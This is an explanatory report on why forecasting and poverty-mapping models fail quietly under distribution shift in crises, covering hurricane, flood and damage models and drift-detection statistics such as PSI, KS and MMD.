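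Adding the community's choice to 26 recorded household characteristics improved Hillebrecht and colleagues' predictions of poverty one year ahead by 25%, but did not improve their predictions for 2007 itself. Communities considered movable possessions, which such tests often leave out, and other facts that the researchers could not observe. A neighbour may know, for example, that a family's main earner is ill. The result supports Yoshida and colleagues' view that better information matters more than a better algorithm, though neighbours can foresee ordinary changes in fortune more easily than a war.

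### A stale model or a lost signal

When a model's accuracy falls because it learned a relation between inputs and outcome that no longer holds, retraining it on new labels fixes the problem. But if the inputs no longer distinguish the cases well, retraining on the same inputs cannot restore the old accuracy.

The roof example contains some of each. The model's error rate was 20% before the lockdown and 35% after it. If the agency then surveyed everyone again and retrained the model, the most accurate rule would be to call every household poor, because most households under both kinds of roof are now poor. That rule would be wrong for 250 of the 1,000 households, or 25%. Retraining would therefore remove 10 of the 15 added percentage points, and the other 5 would remain because roof type now predicts poverty less accurately. The new rule would also be useless for choosing recipients, although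 the underlying probabilities of 90% and 60% would still give a rough ranking.

Retraining would correct the overall poverty rate, since the new probabilities add up to 750 poor households. But an agency with enough new labels to retrain the model could calculate the rate directly from the survey. The agency needs the model mainly to find poor households it has not surveyed, and losing the signal harms that task most.

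People's calls and payments change from day to day, so mobile phone records might avoid this problem. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, tested this in Haiti. They matched 505 people to their records at the country's largest phone company and trained a model to predict an index of 14 household possessions. The first survey was in 2018. The second was by phone in April 2021, and they matched it to phone records from the preceding December to March.

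| Model trained on | Tested on | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | First survey | 0.192 | 0.438 |
| First survey | Second survey | 0.130 | 0.366 |
| Second survey | Second survey | 0.101 | 0.318 |

The older model became less accurate on the second survey, as expected, but the results table shows an even lower score for the model trained on that survey. If the older model had only been out of date, retraining should have brought the score back towards 0.192. The abstract instead describes the older model as 15% to 30% worse than the retrained one, a range that roughly matches the older model's own decline between the two surveys.

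More likely, phone records had become less informative about wealth. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues suggest that the pandemic changed how people used their phones, and that many people may have moved their calls and messages to apps such as WhatsApp. When customers use these apps, the phone company records how much data they use and where, but not whom they contact or how often. The study did not measure how much this contributed.

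The evidence for a lost signal is tentative. With only 505 people, chance could account for much of the gap between 0.130 and 0.101. The older model also had an advantage because it was tested on the people whose earlier records and wealth it had learned from. The second survey was shorter and took place by phone, so its labels may have been less reliable, which would lower any model's score. The table does show that retraining may not solve the problem, so an agency that planned to rely on it would need to test the retrained model as carefully as the old one.

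### Satellite estimates across places and over time

Satellite models that distinguish rich places from poor ones well can still be poor at detecting change over time. Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos (2024) tested the two abilities separately in *Limitations of Non-Traditional Data*, using repeated surveys of 17,445 households in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda, grouped into 2,128 small areas. One model predicted each area's average over all years from satellite images, night lights, rainfall and maps. A second predicted how far the area was above or below its own average in a given year, using only the inputs that change over time.

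| What the model predicts | R² for consumption | R² for possessions |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between places | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Changes within a place | below 0.01 | below 0.04 |
| Both together | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The bottom row shows the score a user would probably see. An R² of 0.49 for yearly wealth estimates looks respectable, but almost all of it comes from nearly constant differences between places. A map could rank districts fairly well every year yet contain almost no information about which had just become poorer.

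Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos trained the model directly on labelled changes, so it was not stale. They also tested other explanations. Using only the years with better images made little difference, and neither did leaving out areas where the survey covered few households, until they had removed so many that the sample itself had changed. Requiring at least three years between observations raised the R² only to 0.02 for consumption and 0.07 for possessions. An earlier satellite model, in *The Local Economic Impact of Mineral Mining in Africa* (2021), did somewhat better. Its predicted changes in wealth had a correlation of 0.35 with surveyed changes, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation.

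A newer model shows that satellite images contain more information about change than these results suggest. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) first trained the model, Tempov, on three million pairs of images, each pair showing one place at two times. They then trained it on census data and tested how well it predicted changes in household possessions over ten years. Its R² was 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique, while older models often scored close to zero.

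A low score from one model does not prove that the data lack the signal. Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos took their image features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the features may have missed patterns that Tempov learned to detect. They also trained on small survey samples, while Zheng and colleagues had full censuses from the start and end of the decade. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 5% of the earlier census labels, the R² for change fell to 0.31 in Malawi and 0.29 in Mozambique.

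Tempov also has an easier task than a crisis model. Ten years is long enough for a growing town to add roads and metal roofs, but a family can lose its income in a week without any change visible in an image. The initial training may even make such losses harder to detect, because it teaches the model to ignore differences between seasons. This helps with long-term trends but could also hide short-lived signs of hardship, such as a failed harvest.

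## Why the outputs still look plausible

When a satellite model misses a family's sudden loss of income, the images may have changed very little. But models also tend to return ordinary values when their inputs are very unusual, such as more rain than in any storm in the training data. The reasons depend on the type of model, but all types always produce the usual kind of answer, however little the input resembles past cases.

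### Classifiers always name a class

A classifier computes a score for each class and usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of class k is

P(k) = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

A damage classifier can turn its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If a building scores 5 for intact, 4 for damaged and 3 for destroyed, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the map shows the building as intact.

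Suppose the classifier receives an image of a tent camp, which fits none of the three classes, and every score is 10 points lower. The probabilities are still 67%, 24% and 9%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The low scores might have alerted an engineer, but the finished map doesn't include them.

### Decision trees repeat old outcomes

A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves. For a numerical outcome, it usually predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. Suppose a tree forecasts a river's peak flow from rainfall, and its leaf for the heaviest rain contains the three storms in the record with more than 80 mm. Their peaks were 180, 210 and 240 cubic metres per second. The tree forecasts their average, 210, for a storm of 90 mm and for one of 200 mm. No tree that averages outcomes this way can forecast more than 240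 from this record, because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it.

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it can't predict values outside the range of its training data either. Boosted trees, such as the HistXGBoost model in the hunger forecasts, add up a series of corrections and can predict somewhat beyond that range. But their predictions also stop changing once an input has passed the last threshold in every tree.

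A linear model fitted to the same storms would forecast higher flows as rainfall increased. If each extra millimetre added 3 cubic metres per second, it would forecast 540 cubic metres per second for the 200 mm storm. That could be badly wrong too, but a linear model will sometimes give an impossible answer, such as a negative flow, which someone may notice.

### Neural networks often drift toward the average

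Neural networks can in principle produce values outside the range of their training data. But *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that a network's outputs often move toward one constant answer as its inputs become less familiar. This is roughly the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a standard classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, and for a model trained to minimise squared error, it is the average outcome.

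Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants called biases. Training fits the weights to patterns in the training data, so an unfamiliar input matches the weights poorly and its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produce something close to the best output a model could give if it gave the same one for every input.

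Suppose the last layer of a poverty model adds a signal from the image to a constant of 40%. In familiar districts the signal ranges from −30 to +30 percentage points, so the estimates range from 10% to 70%. If a disaster changes the images so much that the signal shrinks to a tenth of its usual size, every district gets an estimate between 37% and 43%, all of which are believable poverty rates. Concept shift adds to the error because the constant comes from the old data. If 75% of households are now poor, the map's average is also far too low.

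The evidence covers eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions and several network designs. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The better this classifier did, the closer the original network's outputs were to the constant answer.

They also report exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network and a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved the model's estimates toward the average, but adding speckled noise raised them, possibly because the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A damage model could similarly mistake rough ground for rubble.

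Kang and colleagues also used the drift as a safeguard. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class earns on average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions have drifted to the average will abstain. As images became noisier, these networks abstained more often, while standard classifiers almost never did.

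A damage map would need a carefully chosen penalty for wrong answers. If 90% of the training buildings are intact, answering "intact" earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5 on average, which beats abstaining. A network whose outputs drifted to the training average would then mark every building as intact. Raising the penalty from 4 to 10 would lower the average score to −0.1, and the network would abstain by default.

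### High confidence far from the data

An earlier result, from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), seems to contradict this one. It concerns classifiers made of ReLU units, a very common component that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides all inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear model within each one. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the class scores change at different constant rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same slopes in that region.

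Suppose a hunger model has learned that more rain means better harvests. In the outermost region, its score for "no crisis" exceeds its score for "crisis" by one point for each standard deviation of rainfall above normal. The model then gives "no crisis" a probability of 73% at one standard deviation, 95% at three, and 99.97% at eight. Rain that heavy would probably wash the crop away, but the model had no such case in its training data to learn from.

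The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Kang and colleagues limit the size of the input in their theory and consider what happens when its pattern is new. Hein and colleagues keep the pattern and increase the size without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to images. Unless the software caps input values, the theorem is more relevant to tables of prices, rainfall or displaced people, where a crisis can produce a number many times larger than any before. As a rough guide, predictions are more likely to drift toward the average with satellite images and to become extremely confident with extreme numbers in a table.

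Hein and colleagues found some of both effects when they trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object and recorded the average probability it assigned to its top answer.

| Images | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| New photographs of the same ten kinds of object | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% |
| Photographs from a dataset with 100 other classes | 76% |
| Smoothed random noise | 83% |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but it stayed far above the roughly 10% it would have reached if the predictions had drifted all the way to each class's share of the data. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted about 72% of those from the other 100 classes. An agency that reviewed only cases below that threshold would therefore miss most of the unfamiliar ones.

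Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give all classes equal probability on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise but stayed at 76% on the 100 other classes. The network had learned to recognise noise, which is much easier than recognising unfamiliar images in general. A city after an earthquake looks far more like an ordinary city than random noise, so this training would probably do little to reduce overconfidence in a damage map.

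### Hurricanes left out of training

Weather forecasting offers an unusually clean test of how models handle events more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. FourCastNet forecasts global weather six hours ahead, then uses that forecast as the input for the next six hours.

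Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model without any samples in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

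One of these was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions reached the Category 5 threshold of 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the restricted version, the storm first weakened and then strengthened slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The restricted version therefore forecast a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output showed that this was wrong. It also predicted weakening when the starting data already contained a storm stronger than any in its training set.

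Common checks would have missed the problem. The restricted version did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Its training data still included low pressure in strong storms outside the tropics, but these storms work differently and did not help. A test of physical consistency would not have singled it out either, because wind and pressure near the storm's centre failed to balance as they should in the full version too. A few of the restricted version's forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

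The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed only the western Pacific's strong storms from its training data. It still predicted that the test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 its forecasts were about as good as the full version's. It had apparently learned from similar storms in other oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) applies the same idea to Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented in the region but which a model might predict from similar events elsewhere. This is a good argument for training crisis models on data from many countries, though the damage-mapping contest showed that a wide range of past disasters may not be enough.

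Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one type of extreme weather. They expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly, but they did not test this.

Newer models have improved a great deal. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. Google DeepMind's FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's location than the physics-based forecasts did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score from 2025. But FGN and another model, GenCast, still made peak winds too weak at short and medium range, and the spread of their forecasts did not match their errors. AI models can avoid underestimating winds, however. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, also learned from a dedicated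 database of cyclones and predicts their intensity better than specialised physics-based models.

Good average results can hide failures in rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicted cyclone paths from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

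### Poor places that look average

Poverty maps also pull extremes toward the middle, as in Ndung'u and colleagues' study of displaced people, where the model rated the poorest places too high. This happens even without distribution shift. If a model minimises squared error and the relation between true and predicted scores is roughly linear, its average prediction for places with true score y is

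average score + R² · (y − average score)

Suppose the average wealth score is 50 and the model's R² is 0.5. Places with a true score of 20 will get a predicted score of 35 on average, and places with a true score of 80 will get 65. So an overestimate for the poorest regions doesn't by itself show that the data have shifted. If the predictions move even closer to the average in a crisis, these errors will grow, but the map will still contain only ordinary scores.

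### The dispute over Google's flood model

Google's flood model is the subject of a public dispute about extremes. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model predicted five-year floods at least about as well as the leading global system, GloFAS, predicted one-year floods. A five-year flood is one large enough to occur only about once every five years on average. The model was already part of a public warning system in more than 80 countries.

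*When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same predictions using records from 5,065 river basins and reports F1 scores below 0.03 for 50-year floods and below 0.02 for 100-year floods. The predictions are nowcasts, which estimate today's flow from weather that has already occurred, so forecasts for later days should be no better.

Much of the gap comes from two changes in the scoring. The first is a change in the flow that counts as a flood. Suppose a river's true ten-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but the model always gives 80% of the true flow, so its own ten-year flood is 800. When the river reaches 1,100, the model gives 880. Google counts this as a hit because it compares the observed flow with 1,000 and the model's flow with 800. Li and colleagues compare both flows with 1,000 and count a miss.

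Google's choice to give the model its own threshold is reasonable for a warning system, because issuing alerts when the model passes that threshold can cancel out a constant bias. It is also the only option on a river with no gauge. But it can hide errors in the predicted size of a flood. Li and colleagues point out that it can also count a nearly perfect prediction as a mistake if the model's threshold differs from the one used for observations.

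Second, Li and colleagues required the predicted and observed floods to fall on the same day, whereas Google allowed them to be up to two days apart. For five-year floods, this change alone cut the typical basin's F1 score from about 0.42 to under 0.20. Two days is a long time on a small river, especially when estimating today's flow. But the data are daily, so an error of an hour can turn a flood that peaks around midnight into a miss.

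Li and colleagues also give the model's error rates under Google's scoring. In the table, a false warning is a predicted flood that did not occur under the scoring rule.

| Flood size | Missed, Google's scoring | Missed, stricter scoring | False warnings, Google's scoring | False warnings, stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 94% | 68% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 95% | 79% | 98% |
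| 100-year | 86% | 94% | 83% | 99% |

Under Google's scoring, these rates imply F1 scores of about 0.33 for 10-year floods, 0.21 for 50-year floods and 0.15 for 100-year floods. The stricter scoring lowers the scores for 50-year and 100-year floods by more than four-fifths. But even under Google's scoring, the model missed six out of seven 100-year floods. The earlier results stopped at 10-year floods, so they didn't support a claim that the model was reliable for 100-year floods.

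People may still have received a warning when this table records a miss. For example, a model can predict a 10-year flood when a 100-year flood is coming. The alert still goes out, but officials may evacuate too few people because it describes a fairly ordinary flood.

Li and colleagues found that the model still beat GloFAS under both ways of scoring. They consider GloFAS a weak benchmark and argue that local models are often better, but did not test them on the same floods. The results for the rarest events are also based on limited data, since only about 260 of the basins had a 100-year flood on record.

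The tone of the dispute has softened somewhat. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models*, Razavi, Li and colleagues wrote that "multiple critical flaws" had inflated the model's apparent skill. The 2026 paper accepts that a model's own thresholds can be legitimate in some settings, and thanks the Google team for comments on an earlier draft. Google does not appear to have published a direct reply.

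Google's *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) reports that, at rivers with gauges, version 2 of the model predicts flow six days ahead about as well as version 1 estimated it for the same day. At rivers without gauges, the gain is one day. The paper's main measure, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, compares predicted and observed flow on every day, including ordinary days as well as floods. In public comments, Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz of BOKU University in Vienna note that the paper gives no scores for flood events, although the 2024 paper did. They and two reviewers also note that adding an AI weather forecast made the predicted flow vary less, which could mean that the model underestimates peaks.

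None of this proves distribution shift. Neither side compares the model's accuracy before and after a change in the data, and rare floods are hard to predict even if nothing has changed. Errors in the rainfall data could explain some of the misses, and so could the model's design. The model uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory cells give outputs between −1 and 1. If a two-cell version computes flow as 20 + 300 × the first output + 200 × the second, it can't predict more than 520 however much rain falls.

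In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM and found that this ceiling lay well below the largest flows in the training data. Such a network can therefore fail even on floods no larger than those in its training data. But physics-based models are not necessarily better. In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, LSTMs remained relatively accurate on extreme floods compared with two traditional models.

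### Why users do not notice

A model that fails in a crisis can still produce a smooth map, because neighbouring districts usually have similar inputs and the model tends to make similar errors for them. If it rates every district in a province 20 points too low, the map has lighter colours but is as smooth as before. Independent errors would be easier to notice, because neighbouring districts would differ for no clear reason. Filling gaps in the data also leaves no blank areas that might prompt a user to question the map.

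Past accuracy also increases trust in a model. An official who has seen a model do well for five quiet years has good evidence that it works in such years, but very little about how it would do in a siege. In the hurricane experiment, someone who had compared the full and restricted versions on ordinary weather would have had no reason to prefer either, and would have learned the difference only when a Category 5 storm arrived.

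Experts who know the place can correct for some of this. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* reports research in which machine-learning models could not yet outperform flood forecasts overseen by people, especially for extreme events with long lead times. These forecasters combine a model with their knowledge of the river and local conditions. In a war, where the model's output is least reliable, it is also most likely to go unchallenged, because people with this knowledge may have fled or lost contact.

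Some places lacked the data to check a model's output even before the crisis. *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* (Cohen, 2024) announced forecasts for close to 250,000 points in 150 countries. They include "virtual gauges" where Google either had no data to check the model or had checked it and found the quality too low. Google sensibly puts these on a separate layer for experts. For rivers without gauges, it also looks for past floods in satellite images, but the satellite passes over only every 12 days and can miss a short flood.

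An agency's own decisions can also hide a model's errors. Suppose a model marks 20 of 100 districts as high need, and 15 of them are. Of the other 80, 10 are also in need. Aid teams visit only the 20 marked districts and report that the model was right about 75% of them. If a crisis then pushes another 20 of the unvisited districts into need, the model misses 30 districts instead of 10, but the teams visit the same 20 and again report 75%.

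## Comparing new inputs with old ones

An agency that has visited only 20 of its 100 districts has no outcomes for the other 80, but it has input data for them, such as prices, rainfall and roof types. The simplest way to monitor a model is to compare these new inputs with its training inputs. A drift detector does this with a statistical test and raises an alarm when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, or by more than a fixed limit. It doesn't need outcomes, so an agency can run one from the first day of a crisis.

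### Testing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits numerical inputs. For every possible value, it computes the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 40% of markets in the training data sold maize for $1 a kilo or less, and only 10% do now. If no other price shows a wider gap, the statistic is 0.30. With 100 old and 100 new prices, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.30 would trigger an alarm.

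The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call it something of an industry standard for checking credit scores. It sorts cases into bins and adds up one term per bin:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

Suppose an input has two bins, and the split moves from 50/50 to 70/30. The first bin contributes 0.2 · ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.07 and the second −0.2 · ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.10, so the population stability index (PSI) is about 0.17. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means significant change that calls for action.

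These limits are the same however many cases there are. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) compares them with a rule that depends on that number. With n old cases, m new ones and r bins, the quantity PSI · nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For two bins, it exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. If the old sample is very large, the quantity is close to m · PSI. A PSI of 0.17, which is moderate by the rule of thumb, then gives 3.4 for 20 new households, which could well be chance, but 34 for 200 households, which is too large to be chance.

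The PSI also becomes infinite when a bin is empty. For example, if families now live under tarpaulins but none did in the training data, the old share is zero. Analysts can merge the bin with another or add a small number to it, but if they add a number, the result depends on which one they choose.

### Testing several inputs together

The relationship between inputs can change even when each input keeps the same distribution. Suppose half the households in a region have thatch roofs, the rest have metal roofs, and half of all households own goats. At first the households with thatch roofs own all the goats, but after a drought and a round of aid, the households with metal roofs own them all. Half the households still have thatch roofs and half still own goats, so applying the KS test or the PSI to each input separately would not detect any change.

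Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It assigns every pair of cases a similarity, which is 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as they become more different. It then computes

MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 · average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, an old and a new case are on average as similar as two old ones, and MMD² is zero. In the goat example, two households might score a similarity of 1 if they match on both roof and goats, 0.5 if they match on one, and 0.25 if they match on neither. The average similarity is 0.625 within each period and 0.5 between periods, so MMD² is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. To test whether such a value could be due to chance, the software shuffles the old and new labels many times and recomputes MMD² each time.

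A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on cases it has not seen. If the old and new samples are the same size and do not differ systematically, the classifier will be right about half the time, so a clearly higher score means that the data have changed. An analyst can also look at the cases the classifier scores as most typical of the new data and may recognise what has happened.

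### Detecting a change in a stream

These tests compare two fixed sets of data. When data arrive continuously, someone has to decide how far back the "new" data go. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, and a long one reacts slowly. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a method that chooses the window length automatically.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and, as new ones arrive, considers different ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN signals a change and discards old data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the threshold as

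ε = √[ln(4W/δ) / (2m)]

Here W is the number of values in the window, and δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. m depends on the sizes of the window's two parts, with 1/m = 1/(number of older values) + 1/(number of newer values).

ADWIN usually monitors a model's errors, which requires labels. In the roof example, the error rate rose from 20% to 35% after the lockdown. With δ at 0.05, ADWIN would need just over 500 labelled households from before the lockdown and as many from after it to detect that rise. Even with 5,000 households from before, it would need about 300 from after. An agency that could survey 300 households during a lockdown would already know that something was badly wrong.

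Without labels, an agency can run ADWIN on an input or on the model's average score instead, but ADWIN then detects changes in that number, not in accuracy. Daily rainfall and river levels also tend to resemble the previous day's, so a run of wet days looks like a lasting change. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem of correlated data to future work.

### How many cases a test needs

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, was an early systematic comparison of drift tests. The researchers used two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs of objects. They altered the test images by adding noise, by rotating, shifting or enlarging them, or by removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, then gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 test images.

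An image has too many pixels for most tests to handle well, so Rabanser and colleagues tried several ways of condensing it first. The best was to use the probabilities that the image classifier assigned to each class. They ran a KS test on each class separately and raised an alarm if any test passed a suitably strict threshold.

| Detector | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
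| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The percentages are the share of shifts detected, but detection rates varied widely between shifts. Detecting 54% of large shifts took only 20 images, while detecting the same share of small ones took 10,000. When the change affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Label shift was also hard to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of a single class, the best method detected 7% of cases with 200 images and 70% with 10,000.

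The classifier's own probabilities worked well for detecting shift, which is useful for crisis models because an agency already has these outputs and can store them cheaply. Comparing old and new outputs would help with the poverty model whose estimates narrowed from 10–70% to 37–43%. If both sets of estimates are spread evenly over their ranges, the KS statistic is 0.45, and a hundred districts would be more than enough to detect that. The method misses changes in the inputs that leave the outputs the same.

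### False alarms when nothing has changed

An agency that monitors many inputs will get alarms even when nothing has changed. The hunger dataset of Machefer and colleagues has 83 inputs, so testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce about four false alarms a month if the tests were run monthly. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes each test less sensitive. With 50 new cases and a very large reference set, the gap that triggers a KS alarm rises from 0.19 to about 0.28.

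Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days on a public income dataset, drawing each day's cases from the reference data so that there was no real shift. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than 2 with 200. The chi-squared rule explains why, since with ten bins and 50 new cases the PSI averages about 0.18 by chance alone, close to Singh's limit of 0.2. Fifty interviews per district is realistic for a phone survey in a crisis, so an agency that took its limits from banking could get a false alarm every day.

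The KS test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and caught the strongest injected change on up to 90% of days. MMD with default settings also raised few false alarms, but it missed nearly all the injected changes, which affected only one input, age. The KS result looks better than it should, because fourteen separate tests at the 5% level would normally raise false alarms on many more days. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without it. The findings on the PSI agree with theory and are more reliable.

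Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), a study of internet traffic, reports that the KS test often flagged more inputs as drifted once datasets had more than about a thousand samples. A satellite image has millions of pixels. If the test compares a million old pixels with a million new ones and treats each as independent, a gap of 0.002 is enough to trigger an alarm, and a slightly different sun angle would probably produce a gap that large.

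### Drift and lost accuracy

Even a real change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model has lost. The roof example is the simplest illustration, and the table gives the PSI for roof type in each situation described earlier.

| Situation | Share with thatch | PSI | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| Programme moves to villages with more thatch | 75% | 0.27 | 25% |
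| Poor families arrive, better-off ones leave | 75% | 0.27 | 15% |
| Programme moves to a district with more metal roofs | 25% | 0.27 | 15% |
| Lockdown wipes out wages | 50% | 0 | 35% |

Three situations have the same PSI, just above the threshold for a significant change. The model's error rate rises in one of them and falls in the other two. In one of those two, where poor families arrive, the model also misses twice as many poor households. The PSI is zero for the lockdown, which reduces accuracy by far the most.

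Real data show a similar pattern. *When to Trust a PFN* compared 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 cases. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning the model lost more than 4.8 percentage points of accuracy. MMD detected six of these at least 91% of the time and the seventh 68% of the time. But it also raised an alarm practically every time on five of the seven harmless shifts, including one that had raised accuracy by 9.4 points. Its high detection rate is therefore little evidence that it can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Another method, based on distance from the training data, raised fewer alarms on most of the harmless shifts but detected three moderately harmful ones only 40% to 67% of the time.

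The paper also explains why no monitor of inputs can fully solve this. Accuracy depends on how many cases fall where the model makes mistakes, but a detector reacts to any movement of cases, including movement between places where the model is right. In the roof example, the model is wrong about 30% of thatched households and 10% of metal-roofed ones, so a shift toward thatch lowers accuracy and an equal shift toward metal raises it. An agency that knew these two error rates could weight the alarm accordingly, but the rates can change in a crisis. The paper's proposed monitor did better than the others but still raised an alarm almost every time on two of the harmless shifts.

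The evidence is mixed. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), on models that forecast time series, lists several studies in which the size of a shift predicted the loss of accuracy poorly, but also cites one that found a correlation above 0.60 between the size of the shift and a model's error. That study compared different datasets. An agency needs to know whether this month's change is worse for its own model than last month's, and a correlation across datasets does not answer that.

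Input drift alone can also make a model less accurate. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a fraud detection model that lost accuracy after its inputs shifted, although tests found no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud. Ignoring drift alarms altogether would therefore be a mistake. But Leest and colleagues (2026) describe the link between drift measures and lost performance as weak, and say engineers rely on these measures mainly because labels arrive late or never.

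### Drift detectors in a disaster

A crisis makes each of these weaknesses worse. When a family like the bricklayer's loses its income, a detector monitoring the poverty scorecard has nothing to detect. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same problem in banking, where a scorecard for collecting debts can look stable while rising prices and interest rates make customers less able to pay.

Missing data can also cause a detector to miss a shift. If the worst-hit half of a region stops reporting, the detector compares the old data with new data from only the other half, where little may have changed. Gap-filling can hide the change even when the district stays in the data. If a pipeline keeps repeating the last known price from before the siege, the KS test may detect no change in the market.

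In a large disaster, the more common problem is probably too many alarms. An earthquake changes satellite images, phone records, prices and night lights in the same week. Every detector correctly raises an alarm, but an official with six models still does not know which ones to use. In the BRIGHT Challenge, a detector would very likely have flagged both unseen disasters, yet most of the leading damage models failed in only one.

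The size of the PSI may not help to locate a problem. *REDNET-ML* (2026) describes a model that warns plants on the Omani coast about harmful algal blooms. Comparing the model's scores for 2025 with those for 2017 to 2024 gave a PSI between 1.4 and 5.2, depending on the plant. Even the lowest value is more than five times the limit for a significant change, so the usual rule flags every plant. Pooling the plants gave a PSI of only about 0.79, because differences between them partly cancelled out. The paper reasonably concludes that warning thresholds chosen on older data might not carry over, but the PSI does not show where the warnings have become worse.

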